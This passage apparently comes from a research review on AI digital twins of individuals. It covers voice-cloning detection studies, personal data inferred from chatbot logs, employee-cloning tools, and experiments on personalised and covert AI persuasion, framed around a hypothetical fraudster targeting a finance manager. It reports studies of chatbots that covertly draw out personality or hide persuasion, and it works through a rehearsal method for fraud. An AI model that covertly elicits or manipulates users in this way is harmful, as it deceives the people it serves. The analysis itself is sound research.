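Copying the sound of a voice takes much less data. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe a typical cloning system, which has three parts:

1. **A speaker encoder** turns a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Engineers train it on many speakers so that two clips of the same person get similar numbers and clips of different people get different ones. The words change from clip to clip while the speaker stays the same, so the numbers come to describe mainly timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different even when they say the same word at the same pitch.
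2. **An acoustic model** takes the embedding and any text, and works out what that text should sound like in that voice.
3. **A vocoder** turns the result into audio.

The acoustic model has already learned how speech works from other people's recordings, so the target's recording only has to show which voice to use and can be as short as a few seconds. Some newer systems skip the separate embedding and instead convert the recording into a sequence of sound units, which they continue much as a language model continues a text.

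The separation isn't perfect. Sun and colleagues note that embeddings can pick up background noise or some of the words, and that they capture rhythm, intonation and emotion poorly. A few seconds of the manager asking about a spreadsheet contain little information about how she sounds when she's annoyed. Models trained to minimise average error also tend to make a voice sound more like an average speaker's, losing some of what is distinctive about it.

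*Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) compared speakers who had standard and accented speech with their voice clones. Listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals but easier to understand, apparently because cloning had weakened the accent. Distances between speaker embeddings didn't show the loss after the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's own recordings vary, so software might accept a clone that a listener would find wrong.

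### What listeners can hear

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Reviews of this research often repeat both figures. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using each person's recorded responses to two prompts. Clips in the study averaged about five seconds, so each clone probably needed only around ten seconds of speech.

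For the first figure, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything.

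For the second figure, another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. The 60% therefore describes only the clones, and part of the difficulty was that listeners often mistook real recordings for AI-generated ones.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used the same service but gave it about four minutes of each speaker's voice. Their listeners could hardly tell the clones from real people.

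| | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices included | 72% | 70% |

The longer recordings may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of clips. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, regenerated clones with obvious flaws, and removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings. All of this would make the clones harder to tell from the human recordings. Barrington and colleagues included unscripted speech, and found that listeners did better with it and with longer clips. A live phone call is long and unscripted, and a fraudster can't regenerate a sentence the other person has already heard.

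Listeners' judgments also depend on the other voices they have just heard. In an earlier experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners heard the same real voices alongside generic AI voices, which were easier to recognize as AI, and judged 81% of the real voices to be human.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 participants heard clips of short scam calls and correctly classified only 37.5% as human or AI, when guessing would give 50%. The paper describes this as an inability to tell the difference, but a score so far below 50% suggests that the cues people used misled them. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, and the researchers had written the same "uh"s and "um"s into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Only two people recorded all the human clips, so one unusual speaker could have lowered the score considerably. The AI voices were stock voices rather than clones, so the study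 doesn't show whether anyone would mistake an AI voice for a particular person's.

Papers can also make earlier results on this subject sound more dramatic when they cite them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites an experiment by Mai and colleagues as showing that people detect fake speech at close to chance, but Barrington and colleagues give its result as 70%, and Sun and colleagues as 73%.

### Voices that listeners know

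Most of these listeners had never heard the speakers before. There is much less evidence about listeners who hear the speaker every week, as the manager's colleagues do.

*Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study, found that listeners responded faster to the voices of people they knew but gave those voices lower similarity scores than they gave strangers' voices. The listeners may have judged voices they remembered well more strictly.

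However, people can recognise a voice without finding it a perfect match. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) gave designed characters the cloned voices of familiar people. Participants often recognised whose voice it was, but it didn't evoke their full impression of that person. This matters to a character designer, but a fraudster may only need the manager's colleague to recognise her voice.

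The colleague may also have ordinary explanations for anything odd in the manager's voice on the phone, such as a cold or a bad line. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, argue that a voice isn't fixed like a fingerprint, because it changes with mood, age, health, speaking style and recording equipment. They describe a 1944 report in which Bell Laboratories recognised that one speaker could produce different patterns over different microphones or in different emotional states.

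### What the stranger would need from a conversation

The stranger wouldn't need to steer the conversation to clone the manager's voice. If his budgeting tool accepts spoken requests, her first few questions might be enough, whatever they were about. Refusing to discuss payments wouldn't protect her voice. If she only types, he might still find a recording elsewhere, such as a talk she gave.

Studies that imitated a person's manner and opinions from messages used far more data than voice cloning does. Guo's volunteer supplied ten years of messages, and the Personal Imitation Game used 434,085 messages supplied by its lead author, about 169,000 of which he had sent himself. In Guo's study, adding older messages improved the imitation up to about eight years of history, after which it levelled off and got slightly worse, as measured by software that counts words shared with the real replies.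 Human judges didn't rate these versions, so it's unclear whether a friend would notice the difference between two years of messages and eight.

The researchers used that much data because they had it, and they didn't show that an imitation requires it. Shi's model reached 25.4% with 500 examples. The Personal Imitation Game system could search a huge archive, but each prompt contained only about 25,000 tokens of old messages (very roughly 19,000 words). The autobiography took an hour to write and the personality test took 20 minutes. A steered conversation could plausibly gather much of the same information. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't test the system with each component removed in turn, so nobody knows how much the archive contributed.

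The manager's email archive shows both sides of her relationships, which a chat with the stranger's tool would mostly lack. She might tell the tool that she gets on well with a colleague, but her emails would be much more useful for learning what jokes they share and how she writes when asking that colleague for a favour.

### Fooling someone who isn't looking for an impostor

The judges in the writing experiments were hard to fool because they knew the person and were looking for a fake. A fraudster can often avoid both obstacles. A clerk at a new supplier has never read the impersonated manager's emails, much like the strangers in Guo's study, who preferred a model's replies to the real ones. A hurried colleague knows the manager but has no particular reason to doubt who is writing. Wellyanto and colleagues note that people in everyday conversation usually assume others are who they say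 they are.

The automated calls in Figueiredo and colleagues' trial got secrets out of people without imitating anyone they knew. Voice cloning has also worked in real frauds. Sun and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a British energy company transferred $243,000 after a call that used a synthetic imitation of the voice of its parent company's chief executive. One success doesn't show how often such calls fail, since companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

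The experiments also didn't include any requests to the judges. Their conversations were about elephants, holidays and pizza, but a fraudster has to ask for something, which could make the fraud harder. A message asking the manager's colleague to pay an unfamiliar account is suspicious however well it copies the manager's style, and the colleague can call her on a number they already have.

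## What deployed chatbots and workplace tools already record

The stranger needs weeks of steered conversation because he starts with no data about the finance manager. Her employer and a company whose chatbot she uses already hold records about her, and the more they can learn from those records, the less a steered conversation would add.

Ordinary chatbot histories contain a lot of personal information. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. About a quarter of those messages concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mental state, personality or mood, and 6% money. People disclosed personal information at a fairly steady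 rate, with the first half of a person's history containing 52% of their personal messages on average.

### What ChatGPT saves without a request

ChatGPT's memory feature condenses some of this material into short notes about the user, which it can draw on in later chats. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 of these notes. They came from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained copies of their own data under European privacy law and donated them. (Only 65 of the 80 had any notes.)

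ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without a request containing a word such as "remember" or "store". Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 95%, in 7,051 notes from 766 people in the four countries Zaman and Garimella studied. Both teams searched for particular words and phrases, so they could have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall result.

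Many of the notes are relevant to modeling the user. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for psychological information in the notes and found it in 52% of them. Of those, 73% recorded desires, which include preferences and goals, while only 14% recorded emotions. Nearly four in ten of all the notes therefore recorded a desire. One of the paper's examples describes a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions, which is the kind of thing the stranger hopes to learn about the manager.

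According to the paper's abstract, 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure seems to be the average share of a note's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier notes, and common words would inflate it. In a better test, GPT-4o classified 77% of notes as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana.

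In Zaman and Hoque's study of health disclosures, symptoms made up 16% of disclosures in the chats but 4% in the memory notes, and stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. Background facts given for context, such as age and occupation, rose from about 40% to 62%. These figures mostly contradict the paper's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. The notes can still be very sensitive, but background facts are close to the demographics-only baseline and reveal little about how someone decides.

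An operator doesn't need a memory feature to make such notes. Dash and colleagues gave open models a few examples from five users, and the models wrote notes fairly similar in meaning to ChatGPT's. They could also write notes on messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. Even in conversations that produced at least one note, ChatGPT had saved notes from only about 9% of messages. The stranger could therefore turn his whole transcript into a profile with free software.

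The system has changed since these studies. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI introduced an upgrade that combines past conversations into an evolving profile of the user's preferences, goals and circumstances. Users can read a summary of the profile, though OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave things out. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February, and if a user has personalised advertising switched on, it can use their chats and memories to choose the adverts. It says advertisers can't see the chats or memories.

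So a company already keeps a profile of each user, drawn from ordinary conversation, and can use it to decide which adverts that user sees. Neither team tested whether the notes could predict a user's held-out responses, so it is unknown how accurate a digital twin built from that profile would be.

### What a model can infer from the rest

Removing the obvious personal details from chat logs protects people less than one might expect. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then had Llama 3.3, an open language model, infer three facts about each of 1,057 users from what remained. The paper's results for each group imply these accuracies:

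| | Always guessing the most common group | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket (of four) | 40% | 52% |

Country was the easiest to infer, partly because many Brazilians write in Portuguese. For gender and age, the model relied heavily on stereotypes. It associated questions about software and finance with men, and contemporary interests with youth. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. If the finance manager is a woman of 50, the model would probably describe her as a younger man.

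For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Chat logs were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while search histories were better for gender, religion and income. A company that already has someone's searches may gain little from their chats if it only wants facts like these.

Preferences and habits are more useful for a model of a person, but inferring them from real chats is error-prone. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to list lasting attributes of users from real and synthetic conversations. Annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations. The most common problem was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. The model also recorded the content of tasks as facts about the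 user, such as five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. If the manager asks a chatbot for a stern letter because her boss wants one, her profile may describe her as stern.

The researchers fixed many of these errors by training a small model on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful attributes, then having the first model revise the flagged ones. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. But the annotators could judge only whether the conversation supported an attribute, not whether it was true of the user.

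Chat logs also contain some information about personality. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained classifiers to sort users into three groups on each Big Five trait. The classifiers beat random guessing in several cases. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, their accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline in relative terms, so if the baseline were one in three, accuracy would be 48%.

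*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives a figure of 61%, but this is the best result rather than a typical one. The classifiers did poorly on conscientiousness, which may be the trait that matters most for how someone checks invoices. They were also built on RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, so a current model might do better.

### What steering adds to fifteen messages

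An older experiment, *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), measured more directly what steering adds. It randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three chatbots, all using GPT-4. One acted as an ordinary assistant, another tried to get to know the person, and the third tried to draw out their personality without revealing that it was. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Each sent 15 messages and then filled in a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 estimated their traits from the transcript.

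Some participants were told to make conversation, while others could use the chatbot however they liked. The second group is more like the manager using her budgeting tool. The table shows how well GPT-4's estimates matched participants' questionnaire results, averaged over the Big Five traits.

| What the chatbot did | Correlation across people |
|---|---|
| Acted as an ordinary assistant | 0.11 |
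| Got to know the person | 0.19 |
| Drew out personality | 0.45 |

A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people, and 0.45 for about 20%. People rated the chatbot that drew out their personality about as natural and pleasant as the one that simply got to know them, and both as more natural than the assistant. (The researchers didn't ask whether anyone had become suspicious.)

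Deng and colleagues found no such benefit from adaptive questions, but their fixed questions were already about the right subject, whereas an ordinary assistant asks no personal questions.

The 0.45 probably overstates how much steering would help predict decisions. A chatbot that asks people what they are like collects self-descriptions, as a personality questionnaire does. Park and colleagues' interviews also worked well for predicting traits but failed for predicting choices with money at stake.

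The comparison also matches 15 steered messages against 15 ordinary ones, but a chatbot company has far more than 15. The median user in Zaman and Hoque's data had sent 427. Desmarais reports that the classifiers of Cögendez and colleagues did better with longer histories, so a large archive might make up for some or all of the lack of steering. Neither study tested this. For now, the evidence that steering is worthwhile is much stronger for the stranger, who has no archive, than for OpenAI.

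### Colleague Skill

Employers have archives too. On 30 March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a free program called Colleague Skill. It turns a coworker's messages and documents into a "skill", a set of written instructions that an AI agent reads before doing a task, which is a way of putting the coworker's data in the prompt.

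The project started partly as a joke. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou called it a whim and built it in under four hours to save people from repetitive work. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) describes a deliberately provocative pitch that the program would copy a departing colleague's personality, style and ways of avoiding blame. More than 10,000 people starred the program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within five days. Others soon made versions for bosses, academic supervisors and former partners.

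Stars measure interest, not whether any of these skills resembled the person. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) later made much more modest claims in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, which describes a file format and a way to create, correct and share the files. They explicitly don't claim that a skill reproduces a person faithfully or improves anyone's work, and leave both questions to future studies.

Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested files of a similar kind, made from the public work of four well-known experts. (Kassis works for the company that makes the tool.) The experiments separated three things that a skill might provide:

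- **Knowledge.** With the file, an agent correctly answered all 20 questions about an expert's obscure positions, and without any source material it never got more than 10. But the questions came from the same pages as the file, and a simple keyword search of those pages got 15 to 17.
- **Manner.** AI judges had to pick the expert from four names, so guessing would score 25%. They were right about 78% of the time for short questions and 55% when the agent also had material about the task to work from. On longer engineering tasks they did barely better than chance.
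- **Judgment.** The agent scored at least 94% on the test problems with or without the file, so they were too easy to show whether it had made the agent decide as the expert would.

A coworker's skill might do better or worse. Language models already contain a good deal of information about famous experts, and profiles that the model wrote without sources were at least as recognisable as those made from sources. A model has no such information about the finance manager, so all of it would have to come from her records.

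### The stand-in in Shandong

The best-known example of replacing someone this way comes from a gaming company in China's Shandong province. According to City News Service, the company used a former HR specialist's chat logs, documents and work habits to build an AI stand-in, which answered routine HR questions, drafted meeting invitations and made spreadsheets. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* adds that the stand-in also made slide presentations, and confirms that the employee had consented. A colleague called the stand-in "a bit dumb" and said it could only follow simple instructions.

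These tasks hardly require a model of a particular person. An ordinary AI assistant with access to the company's HR policies might have done them as well as the stand-in did, and none of the accounts mentions comparing the two. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that the company also used the employee's decision-making habits, but there is no evidence that the stand-in made decisions as the employee would have.

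The accounts differ even on whether the employee was a man or a woman. They also don't establish that the company used Colleague Skill, which was nine days old when City News Service published its article.

Still, an employer has a record of what people actually did, which a chatbot company mostly lacks. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta captures employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. Meta's stated purpose is to build agents in general, not to imitate anyone in particular. But records of behaviour could help to model a person's decisions, where interviews failed. The finance manager's employer can look up every invoice she approved or refused. She might explain her reasons in a steered conversation, but it could hardly be a better record of her choices.

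Some workers have tried to make their records less useful. Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that a tool called "anti-distillation.skill" appeared within a week of Colleague Skill going viral. The new tool rewrites documents so that they remain correct but contain little of value. The manager could do this to a handover document, but she can't rewrite years of emails that other people have received, and she could falsify her payment record only by approving the wrong payments.

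### Cases of impersonation and cases of elicitation

In known incidents, people have built profiles and imitations of specific individuals, and people have drawn information out of others through conversation. Incidents that combine the two are much harder to find.

| Case | What happened | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hanns Scharff's wartime interrogations | Elicitation, with no model of the prisoner | Conversation |
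| Fraud against a British energy company, 2019 | Imitation of a chief executive's voice | A recording of unknown origin |
| GoLaxy | Profiles of members of the US Congress, according to documents that GoLaxy disputes | Harvested data |
| Forum user in Anthropic's threat report | Profiles of victims | Browsing records |
| Shandong company | Stand-in for a former employee | Work records, with consent |
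| "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" | Imitation of a Chinese university admissions consultant | Books, interviews and other public material |

Elicitation was impossible in the last case, which Qian and Yu describe, because the consultant had already died. The $129 million fraud indictment alleges AI impersonation, which doesn't by itself require eliciting anything from the people impersonated.

There is no evidence in any of these cases that someone steered a conversation to get a person's data and then built a model of that person from it. It may still have happened, because a target who never noticed the steering would have nothing to report, and intelligence services rarely publish their methods.

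Of the deployed tools, commercial chatbots come closest to steering conversations to gather data for a model of a specific person. *Bowling with ChatGPT* linked successful steering to more disclosure, and ChatGPT saves some of what people disclose. But these findings come from different conversations, and neither shows a chatbot steering anyone in order to learn about them.

Individual cases also can't show how common any of this is, because they over-represent frauds that someone discovered and products that attracted attention.

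They also rarely show whether the model of the person made a difference. The energy company might have paid a caller who did a passable impression without AI. To find out what a model of the target adds, someone would have to make the same request with and without it.

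## Whether a model of a person makes persuasion stronger

The chatbot may first use persuasion to get the finance manager to talk, as the chatbots in Zhan and Zhang's trials did. Later, the stranger may use the finished model to persuade her to do something, such as approve a payment. Even a detailed model of her might not make his request more convincing, so this later use needs its own evidence.

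To measure what knowledge of a person adds to persuasion, researchers have to compare the same persuader with and without that person's data, but many studies of personalised persuasion make a different comparison. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested adverts tailored to 400 people's personalities, some by a language model and some by human experts. People's preferences split 51.1% to 48.9%, so the model tailored adverts about as well as the experts did. This doesn't show that tailoring helped.

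### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

The most widely cited figure has the same problem. It comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

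When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no facts. That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the data. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human's, so the facts themselves raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 divided by 1.219). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

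The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the personal facts may have had no effect or more than doubled the odds. The original paper called the difference significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and raised the *P* value from 0.04 to 0.07. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misquotes the larger number, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

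Human opponents who received the six facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, though that difference could easily be chance.

### Less than half a point in a much larger experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a small effect. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. On average, those who had a persuasive conversation moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did.

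Giving the model personal data added 0.43 points to this, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of using the data added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most promising reply, with open models | 2.3 |
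| The same software, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data | 0.4 |

The data were also better than Salvi's six facts. They included how strongly the person agreed with the statement beforehand and their written explanation of why. Some versions added demographics, party affiliation and trust in AI. A steered conversation would try to obtain information like a person's own reasons for their view on the exact issue, but here those reasons added very little to persuasion.

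One likely reason is that the models without personal data could learn about the person during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. If someone says they oppose a tax because of their small business, the model can respond to that without a profile. The 0.43 points are therefore what personal data add when the model can already learn from the person's replies. Personal data might add more to a single email, where a model without them has no replies to learn from.

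In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, single messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's demographic attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it used more attributes. The paper gives two possible explanations. The best argument on an issue may be the best one for nearly everybody, in which case a more accurate model of the person wouldn't help. Or GPT-4 may have been wrong about what people with those attributes believe, and a more accurate model would help correct that.

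In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that this null result doesn't show that personalisation can't work. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and expected later experiments to find some advantage.

### When the profile is wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested accurate and inaccurate tailoring with money at stake. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts targeted the person's own group, some no particular group, and some an opposite group, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. People could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

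In the first experiment, with 658 people, accurately tailored posts didn't raise significantly more in donations than generic ones. In the second, with 642, accurately tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and wrongly tailored posts 11.0%. The gain from accurate tailoring was about a quarter of a cent. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both experiments, but the human-written ones were new, and this time their writers had tailored them to people like themselves. The different result may be due to these new posts or to chance.

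People also rated how persuasive each post was, from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, accurate tailoring made almost no difference to the average rating of GPT-4.5's posts (4.93, compared with 4.94 for generic posts), while wrong tailoring lowered it to 4.55. Wrong tailoring didn't significantly lower the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers tailored less heavily.

These profiles were wrong about almost everything, whereas a twin of the manager would be partly right. Still, a stranger who relies on a poor model of her could do worse than if he wrote to her without one.

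### Data the person doesn't know she is giving

The smallest trial found the largest effect of personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics they had chosen. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, which the headset recorded throughout. When the chatbot had these data, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07. They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

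Unlike the other version, the chatbot with the data was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions as well. Any of these differences could have made it more persuasive. In a preliminary test, judges noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and an instruction to use them, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the data alone. So the data affected what the chatbot wrote, but the trial can't show whether they caused the extra persuasion.

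Heart rate and pupil size also reflect a person's state at a given moment rather than their lasting traits. A stranger who had a twin of the manager but no live connection to her wouldn't know whether she was tense when she opened his email.

### Opinions are a poor guide to actions

Most of these experiments measured opinions or ratings, but the stranger wants an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether language models could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation about something else.

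The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The combinations and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, though with so few data points the true figures could be quite different. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

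This makes it risky to apply the 0.43 points from the 2025 experiments to a payment. Personal data might add more or less to actions than to opinions, and the petition experiments didn't vary personal data.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, which suggests another use for a model of a person. A company with a million users might gain more by using models to find people already inclined to act than by tailoring its message to each user. A fraudster who has already chosen the manager as a target can't benefit from this.

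People can also find a persuader convincing without doing what it wants. In an experiment in Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but their donations did not differ between AI advice, human advice and no advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did find an AI advantage in donations over professional canvassers, in a setting where both sides were trying to get the donation.

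### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An AI company might have both a person's trust and years of data about them. The closest study to that situation is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. People who already used another AI could import a document describing their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation.

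Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Others used the unmodified assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the question, hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

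The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of the people in the hidden group never saw it mentioned. But that explains only part of the gap, because even if those people didn't change their minds at all, the other 60% moved by only about 0.057 on average, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant was instructed to mention basic income only in passing, so most people got a few remarks instead of an argument.

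Velez and colleagues didn't vary how much the assistant knew about each person, so a detailed profile might have helped it find better openings. Their result also applies more to a company trying to shift opinions than to the stranger, who hides his purpose but has to make his request openly.

### Predicting how someone will rate a message

A twin could also help by choosing between messages instead of writing them. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, tested this with 301 smokers aged 18 to 30. Each had used five-point scales to rate ten messages about quitting for content quality, help in coping with cravings and help in quitting. The researchers gave language models each person's profile and ratings of seven messages, then had the models predict the person's ratings of the other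 three.

The best twins predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for content, 45% for coping and 49% for quitting. Models that had the profile but none of the person's ratings reached 39% at most. When the five ratings were merged into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins reached 75%, 66% and 70%. The 75% for content is only six points above what GPT-4o-mini got from the profile alone. GPT-4o-mini was presumably predicting a favourable rating for nearly everyone, because its agreement with people's ratings was about what chance would produce.

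The twins were about as accurate with one earlier rating as with seven. Han and colleagues see this as helpful for health services, which might need only a few ratings from a new user before choosing messages for them. If so, the stranger could also learn what he needs from a single reaction.

The result can equally mean that six more ratings of the same kind gave the twins almost no new information, since they still got the exact rating wrong more than half the time. On this reading, weeks of conversation wouldn't help the stranger much either.

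Both readings could be partly right. One rating, like the single reaction that Deng and colleagues gave their twins, may show how generously someone rates things but not which of two messages they would prefer, and six more ratings may reveal little about that preference too. Accuracy may also understate what the later ratings contributed, since two stricter measures of agreement varied more with the number of ratings than accuracy did.

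Nobody rated the same message twice in this study, so the smokers' test-retest consistency is unknown. If it was only 55%, the twins were already close to the limit of possible accuracy, and more data couldn't have helped much. Seven ratings also provide far less data than a long conversation, which could contain other kinds of information.

Han and colleagues also had the twins pick the best messages. People had rated these picks higher than randomly chosen messages, and less than half a point below the messages they had rated highest. But the twins could have done this by picking messages that most people like, so this is weak evidence that a twin can choose for an individual. Han and colleagues also caution that a high rating may not mean that a message changes behaviour.

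### The rehearsal argument

The first section described the stranger trying a dozen versions of a request on the manager's twin before sending her one. In an ordinary fraud, each failed attempt might alert her. A twin doesn't remember earlier attempts unless he wants it to, and it can't warn anyone. This is probably the most worrying use of a twin, but it works only if four things are true:

1. He can write versions that differ in how well they would work on her.
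2. The twin ranks those versions roughly as her own reactions would.
3. The version that works best on her is better than the one he would choose using a model of finance managers in general.
4. The advantage survives until she reads the message and decides what to do.

The petition experiments give a rough idea of how much versions differ in effect. All eight strategies raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. These are averages over thousands of people, however, and the strategies could differ more for one person if what works on her fails on others.

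*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of Peng and colleagues' paper, provides some direct evidence on whether twins react to persuasion as people do. It reports that twins changed their attitudes less than people did when prompted to consider the opposing view, though slightly different wording may explain this. Twins also reacted less than people to imagining conflict or time pressure, and more to imagining pain. Uneven reactions like these can lead a twin to put the versions in the wrong order, which would not happen if it underreacted to everything equally.

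Suppose the stranger rehearses three requests that differ only in how much explanation they give. The twin, like those in several studies, is more analytical than the real person. (The numbers are invented.)

| Request | Chance that the twin approves | Chance that the manager approves |
|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | 60% | 15% |
| Some explanation | 35% | 25% |
| Almost none | 20% | 40% |

He sends the long explanation expecting a 60% chance of success, but the actual chance is 15%. Picking a request at random would have given him a 27% chance on average, so the rehearsal lowered his chance of success while making him more confident.

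A twin doesn't have to be this wrong to mislead him. Suppose that he writes 12 versions, that her real chance of approving them varies around some average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the twin's scores vary by the same amount. If both follow a bell curve, the version with the highest score will on average beat a random one by

gain = *r* × 5 × 1.63

Here *r* is the correlation between the twin's scores and her real chances across the 12 versions, and 1.63 is how many standard deviations above average the best of 12 random draws tends to be. With a perfect twin, he gains 8.1 points. With an *r* of 0.2, he gains 1.6, although the predicted gain is still 8.1. The gap arises because the version with the top score tends to be one whose score is too high. Rehearsing 100 versions would raise the predicted gain to 12.5 points but the real one to only 2.5.

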